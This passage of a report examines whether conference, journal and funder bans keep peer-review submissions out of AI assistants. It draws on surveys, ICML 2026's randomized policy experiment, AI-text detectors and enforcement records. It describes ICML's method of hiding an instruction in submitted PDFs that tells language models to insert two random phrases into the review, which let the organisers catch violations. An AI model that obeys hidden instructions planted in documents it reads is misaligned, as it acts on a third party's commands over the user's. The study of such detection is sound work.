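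Few reviewers could inspect the code behind a fingerprint, and almost none would do it for a single paper. A venue could pay an expert to inspect it once for all its submissions, so the technique is better suited to venue-run systems than to tools that reviewers choose themselves.

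## Whether bans keep submissions out of AI assistants

Most venues protect submissions by forbidding reviewers to upload them to AI assistants, and few run AI systems of their own. A ban works only to the extent that reviewers obey it. Surveys and one large experiment since 2025 give some idea of how many do.

### How many reviewers use AI

The most quoted figure comes from a survey of 1,645 researchers that Frontiers, the open-access publisher, ran in May and June 2025. Its press release, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools and mentions drafting reports and summarizing findings as common uses. Reviewers have to give an assistant the findings they want summarized, so some of them probably supplied unpublished results. The release gives no figure for how many did so or how many had permission.

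NISO, a US standards body for publishers and libraries, reports in *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) that only 24% of researchers had used AI for peer review in 2024. Other accounts of the survey describe the 24% as reviewers who had increased their use, so it would be unsafe to conclude that use doubled in a year. NISO's regional figures vary widely, from 77% for China and 65% for Africa to 46% for Europe and 31% for North America.

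A smaller survey by IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, found less AI use. In *How is AI used in peer review?*, Feetham-Walker (2025) reports that about a third of the 348 respondents said they used AI tools in reviewing, and most said they would be uncomfortable if someone used AI to assess their own work. IOP Publishing notes that many publishers forbid what these reviewers do, and concludes that current policies "are not preventing widespread use".

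Both surveys relied on volunteers, and both grouped reviewers who had broken a rule with those who had not, so neither can show whether a rule changes what reviewers do.

### The ICML experiment

ICML, a machine-learning conference, banned language models from reviewing in 2025. In 2026 it ran two policies side by side. It received 24,661 submissions that year, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers. The strict policy forbade any use of language models, except accidental use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use "privacy-compliant" tools to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, which appeared in September, reports the results.

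The organisers first asked authors and reviewers which policy they wanted. For 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%), the authors required the strict policy. Any of those authors who also reviewed for the conference had to accept the strict policy themselves. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the strict policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and half would accept either. ICML did not put any reviewer who preferred the permissive policy under the strict one.

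The experiment used the papers whose authors had allowed AI. The organisers chose 10% of these at random, 1,686 papers, and had them reviewed under the strict policy. Because the choice was random, a difference between the two groups would be an effect of the policy, but there was almost no difference in outcomes. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and half of that gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for length.

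The organisers also randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed AI, putting 1,008 under the strict policy and 912 under the permissive one. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002.

These results remove one objection to bans, since forbidding AI seems to reduce the quality of a venue's decisions very little. They are weaker evidence about how AI affects reviews. Many reviewers under the strict policy used a language model anyway, which would shrink any difference between the groups, and the area chairs rated reviews without checking whether every criticism was correct. The main drawback of a ban is the extra time reviewers spend. Of the reviewers who used a model, 76% said it had saved them time.

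### Hidden phrases

ICML enforced the strict policy with a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling language models to include both phrases in the review. Software then searched the reviews for the pair.

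A false alarm would require a reviewer to write both phrases by chance. Because the draw is random, the organisers can calculate how likely that is without assuming anything about how people write. Suppose a review happens to contain k of the dictionary's phrases. The chance that both of the phrases drawn are among them is

k(k − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999)

For k = 8, this is about two in a billion. If all of the roughly 53,000 strict-policy reviews contained eight such phrases, the chance of any false alarm would be about 1 in 10,000. Eight is only an illustration, but the organisers' statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), gives the same probability. People also read every flagged review, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it.

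The method flagged 795 reviews (1.5% of those under the strict policy) by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers (authors who must review in return for submitting), and ICML rejected their 497 submissions. It deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. The same method flagged about 2.9% of some 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action on those it flagged.

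The method misses far more reviewers than it wrongly flags. It can catch only a reviewer who gave the PDF to a model and then used the model's text, and Agarwal and colleagues think it may catch only "the most egregious and careless" cases. Even when a reviewer does both, the model may not follow the hidden instruction, although most models followed it more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline.

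A flagged review is still the best available evidence that the submission itself went into a model. It doesn't prove that a company received the submission, because a model running on the reviewer's own laptop could also have followed the instruction.

### From 1.5% to 48%

The researchers also measured rule-breaking with an anonymous survey and with Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Both methods gave much higher figures.

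| Measure | Strict policy | Permissive policy | Does it show that the submission went into a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contained both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% | Only for some uses |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 47.8% | 63.0% | No |

The survey ran for two weeks in July 2026 and drew 1,486 valid responses, from fewer than a tenth of the people eligible. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the strict policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a model. The researchers had excluded everyone ICML had caught. Winners of the conference's top reviewing award made up 41% of the reviewers who answered but 25% of all reviewers, though correcting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%. People who had knowingly broken the rule also had little reason to reply, so the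 true rate is probably higher.

For the third row, the researchers ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classed 52.2% of reviews of strict-policy papers as human-written, against 37.0% for permissive-policy papers. Not all of the remaining strict-policy reviews were violations, because the policy tolerated accidental use through grammar checkers, which can be enough for Pangram to class a text as mixed.

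Neither of the larger figures measures uploads. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to polish her own paragraph breaks the strict policy and may change Pangram's output, but she can do this without showing the chatbot the paper. Her paragraph may still reveal one of the paper's results. Across both policies, 74% of the reviewers who used a model used it to edit or polish their own text, and 66.5% used it to understand the paper. The latter often involves uploading some of the paper, but the survey's wording also covered questions about background concepts.

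If the 22.5% who admitted breaking the ban did so in the same proportions, about 15% of strict-policy reviewers used a model to understand a paper. That is a guess based on self-reports, and some of those reviewers will have asked only about background. The strict policy covered about 11,000 reviewers. If 22.5% of those whom ICML did not catch had used a model for something, they would number about 2,400, which suggests that the hidden phrases caught roughly one rule-breaker in six.

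### What text detectors can prove

Venues that can't hide phrases in their PDFs might use a detector such as Pangram to enforce a ban. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. They started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote by 2017, before chatbots could have helped, and had language models write new reviews of the same papers or polish the old ones.

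The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, did well on reviews written entirely by AI or by humans. Pangram labelled 98.3% of the AI-written reviews as AI and GPTZero 95.8%, while for human reviews the rates were 0% and 1%. Both detectors flagged human reviews more often when a model had polished them. Pangram labelled 3.1% of these as AI and GPTZero 3.4%. Pangram's rate was 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing and 5.5% when a version of Qwen did, so two reviewers who used different assistants in the same way would face different risks of being flagged.

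NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, and Saha and colleagues calculate that even a 3% error rate could produce 2,250 wrongful accusations. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that people wrote every review and had a model polish it. In a more realistic mix of 1,000 reviews, a model might have written 100 and polished 600, while people wrote the other 300 without help. Pangram would label about 98 of the 100 and 19 of the 600 as AI. If the venue allowed polishing, about 16% of the people it accused would have followed its rules.

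A complete ban largely avoids this problem, because a polished review then breaks the rule too, so flagging it is no longer a mistake. But Pangram would miss many of these violations, since it labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human-written. Saha and colleagues conclude that venues cannot yet enforce a rule that allows only polishing. They add that a total ban also has drawbacks, such as preventing reviewers from saving time.

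The same weakness affects published estimates of AI use. Pangram's makers announced in 2025 that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think the figure probably includes many reviews that people and models wrote together. When they had a model expand a human reviewer's main points into a full review, Pangram labelled more than 90% of the results as AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which classified reviews from *Nature Communications*, warns that such percentages probably understate how many reviewers had some help from AI. Both warnings can be right, because a figure that is too high for fully AI-generated reviews may still be too low for reviews written with any AI help.

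For confidentiality, a detector's main fault is that it examines the text of the review rather than what the reviewer uploaded. A reviewer who uploads a manuscript, has the assistant explain it and then writes the report alone has disclosed the submission but leaves no trace in the text. A reviewer who uses an assistant to translate her own cautious remarks from German may be flagged without having disclosed anything of value. Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish a review added more new content when they also had the manuscript, and that Pangram flagged such reviews more often, but the link is much too weak to show what any one reviewer uploaded.

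### What a ban achieves

The best evidence that bans work comes from ICML reviewers who were randomly assigned to a policy. The AI detector Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the strict policy and 35.4% under the permissive one. Pangram makes mistakes, but it classified reviews without information about the policy, so the gap of about 13 points is hard to explain unless the ban changed what some reviewers did.

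Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 61.7% cited the policy, and only a small number raised privacy or confidentiality. If a venue lifted its ban and trusted reviewers to protect manuscripts unprompted, it would therefore be relying on a motive that few of them mention.

The usual alternative to a ban is partial permission, and reviewers broke that too. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it expressly forbade, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, compared with 22.5% who admitted breaking the ban. The forbidden uses mostly involved judging papers, so these admissions do not show that reviewers ignored the privacy conditions. Reviewers who explained their lapses often said they were unsure what was allowed. A ban is easy to understand, but 124 of the 1,281 reviewers who answered the question could not say which policy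 they had been under.

Rejecting a reviewer's papers as punishment is also much easier to justify under a clear rule than under a vague duty of confidentiality. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns reviewers who are also authors that all their submissions may be rejected if they break the policy on language models. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the reviewers they punished had explicitly agreed not to use a model, and that the organisers made no judgement about intentions.

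There is less evidence about journals. At a congress on peer review in Chicago in September 2025, researchers presented a study of 29,544 reviews for the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. According to *AI and Peer Review*, a report on the congress by the publishing-technology company HighWire Press, the share of reviews with detectable AI use fell by half when the journals banned it, but soon climbed again. This shows that announcing a ban once isn't enough to keep AI use down, but not that the ban was ineffective, as HighWire Press calls it. Reviewers everywhere were using AI more each year, and without a comparison to similar journals that had no ban, nobody can tell how high the rate would otherwise have been.

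### Where the forbidden use goes

Opponents of bans argue that bans push reviewers towards accounts that protect submissions less. A reviewer whose university has a contract with OpenAI may use a personal account for a forbidden upload because administrators might see it on the university account, even if the personal account's terms allow training. A venue that bans AI also cannot easily tell reviewers to switch off training before uploading.

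There is some direct evidence on accounts. The ICML survey asked reviewers which tools they had used and with what kind of access. ChatGPT made up 53% of the tools they named, Claude 23% and Gemini 15%. Reviewers gave the type of access for 333 of these:

| Type of access, in reviewers' own words | Share |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% |
| Pro, Max or Plus | 16.5% |
| Enterprise or university licence | 16.2% |
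| Free | 7.2% |

"Standard" most likely means a personal account, because the survey form contrasted a standard subscription with a workplace or university licence. If so, about five in six accounts were personal. The researchers note that this doesn't show whether a reviewer met the privacy conditions, because it doesn't include whether training was switched off.

The figures do not settle the argument about displacement, because the researchers did not separate them by policy. More than half of the reviewers who used a model were under the permissive policy, so personal accounts seem to be the usual choice even for reviewers who are allowed to use one. ICML gave area chairs no specific rule on AI, and they named an institutional licence in 39% of 41 cases. However, area chairs are generally more senior and may simply have better access to such a licence. No study seems to have compared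 which accounts reviewers use with and without a ban.

How much displacement would make a ban counterproductive depends on how much use it prevents. Let u₀ be the number of uploads when a venue allows AI and s₀ the share that go through accounts whose provider may train on them, and let u₁ and s₁ be the same quantities under a ban. The ban reduces the number of submissions open to training if

u₁ × s₁ < u₀ × s₀

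In the worst case, every forbidden upload goes through such an account, so s₁ = 1, and the ban helps only if s₀ is greater than u₁/u₀. In the ICML survey, u₁/u₀ is about 22.5/91.5, or 25%, so a ban would do harm only if fewer than a quarter of permitted uploads were open to training. In Pangram's results for the randomly assigned reviewers, it is about 52/65, or 80%, so a ban could easily do harm. Neither measure counts uploads, the survey compares groups that partly chose their own policy, and nobody has measured s₀. On either estimate, though, a ban reduces how often submissions reach an AI company at all.

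The second objection is that bans encourage concealment, since a reviewer who has broken a ban will not ask the editor whether a tool is safe. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees said they used AI in ways their employer forbade, and over half had hidden their use. But people also conceal AI use where it is allowed. HighWire Press reports that only 7% of authors disclosed using AI in 25,114 submissions to BMJ journals, which ask authors to declare it, while independent surveys suggested that 50% to 76% did use it. Lifting a ban would probably bring less candour than the ban's opponents hope.

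The most common objection among ICML's respondents was about fairness. Many thought no rule on AI could be enforced, and some said that such rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Reviewers who obey a ban spend more time on their reviews, while most of those who break it are never caught. Rejecting a reviewer's papers also penalises co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. Other respondents agreed that rules could not be enforced but wanted a complete ban, because they expected any permitted use to expand gradually.

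### Enforcement by funders and journals

Unlike most venues, ICML had a test that could prove a reviewer had uploaded a submission to an AI assistant, and it could penalize most of the reviewers it caught because they had submitted papers of their own.

Funders can impose harsher penalties but rarely have proof of a violation. NIH presented its 2023 ban as a clarification of its existing confidentiality rules, so the same penalties should apply. There seems to be no published case of NIH punishing a reviewer for using an AI assistant, and NIH does not appear to publish figures on violations. Since it distributes applications electronically, it could in theory test reviewers as ICML did. But it would have to alter applicants' documents, and a mistake could have much more serious consequences than a rejected conference paper.

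According to Science, the Australian Research Council banned grant reviewers from using generative AI in 2023, one week after an anonymous Twitter account, ARC_Tracker, reported that some applicants had received reviews that seemed to come from ChatGPT. Applicants can help catch reviews written by AI, but they can't detect that a reviewer uploaded the proposal to an AI assistant and then wrote the review without its help.

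The European Research Council's (ERC) *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) treats uploading any part of a proposal to an online tool as a breach, and warns reviewers that they may also expose themselves to commercial liability. But it lets them polish or translate their reports with AI as long as they disclose no personal information or parts of the proposal and don't ask the AI for arguments. A text detector would therefore be almost useless as evidence of a breach at the ERC, because a report that reads like ChatGPT's prose may come from a reviewer who followed every rule.

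Some conferences use detectors only to decide which reviews people should examine. For 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose their use of language models instead of banning it, and planned penalties for those who did not comply. According to Saha and colleagues, ICLR used detectors as a first filter and passed suspicious reviews to senior members of the programme committee. They add that conferences usually punish reviewers only on evidence they can verify, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. Such a reference shows that the reviewer was careless with a model's output, but a reviewer can include one without having uploaded anything.

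Journals are in the weakest position to enforce a ban. Their reviewers are volunteers who usually have no paper under consideration at the same journal, so editors can't penalize them by rejecting their work. Editors may also not notice violations. IOP Publishing says it is often difficult to tell a report that AI wrote from one that a reviewer merely rewrote with a chatbot. HighWire Press reports that at JAMA Network, reviewers who declared using AI took 12.6 days on average, compared with 11.8 for the others, and editors rated the two groups' reports about the same. If declared use makes no visible difference to a report, editors are unlikely to spot undeclared use, let alone find out whether the reviewer gave the assistant the manuscript.
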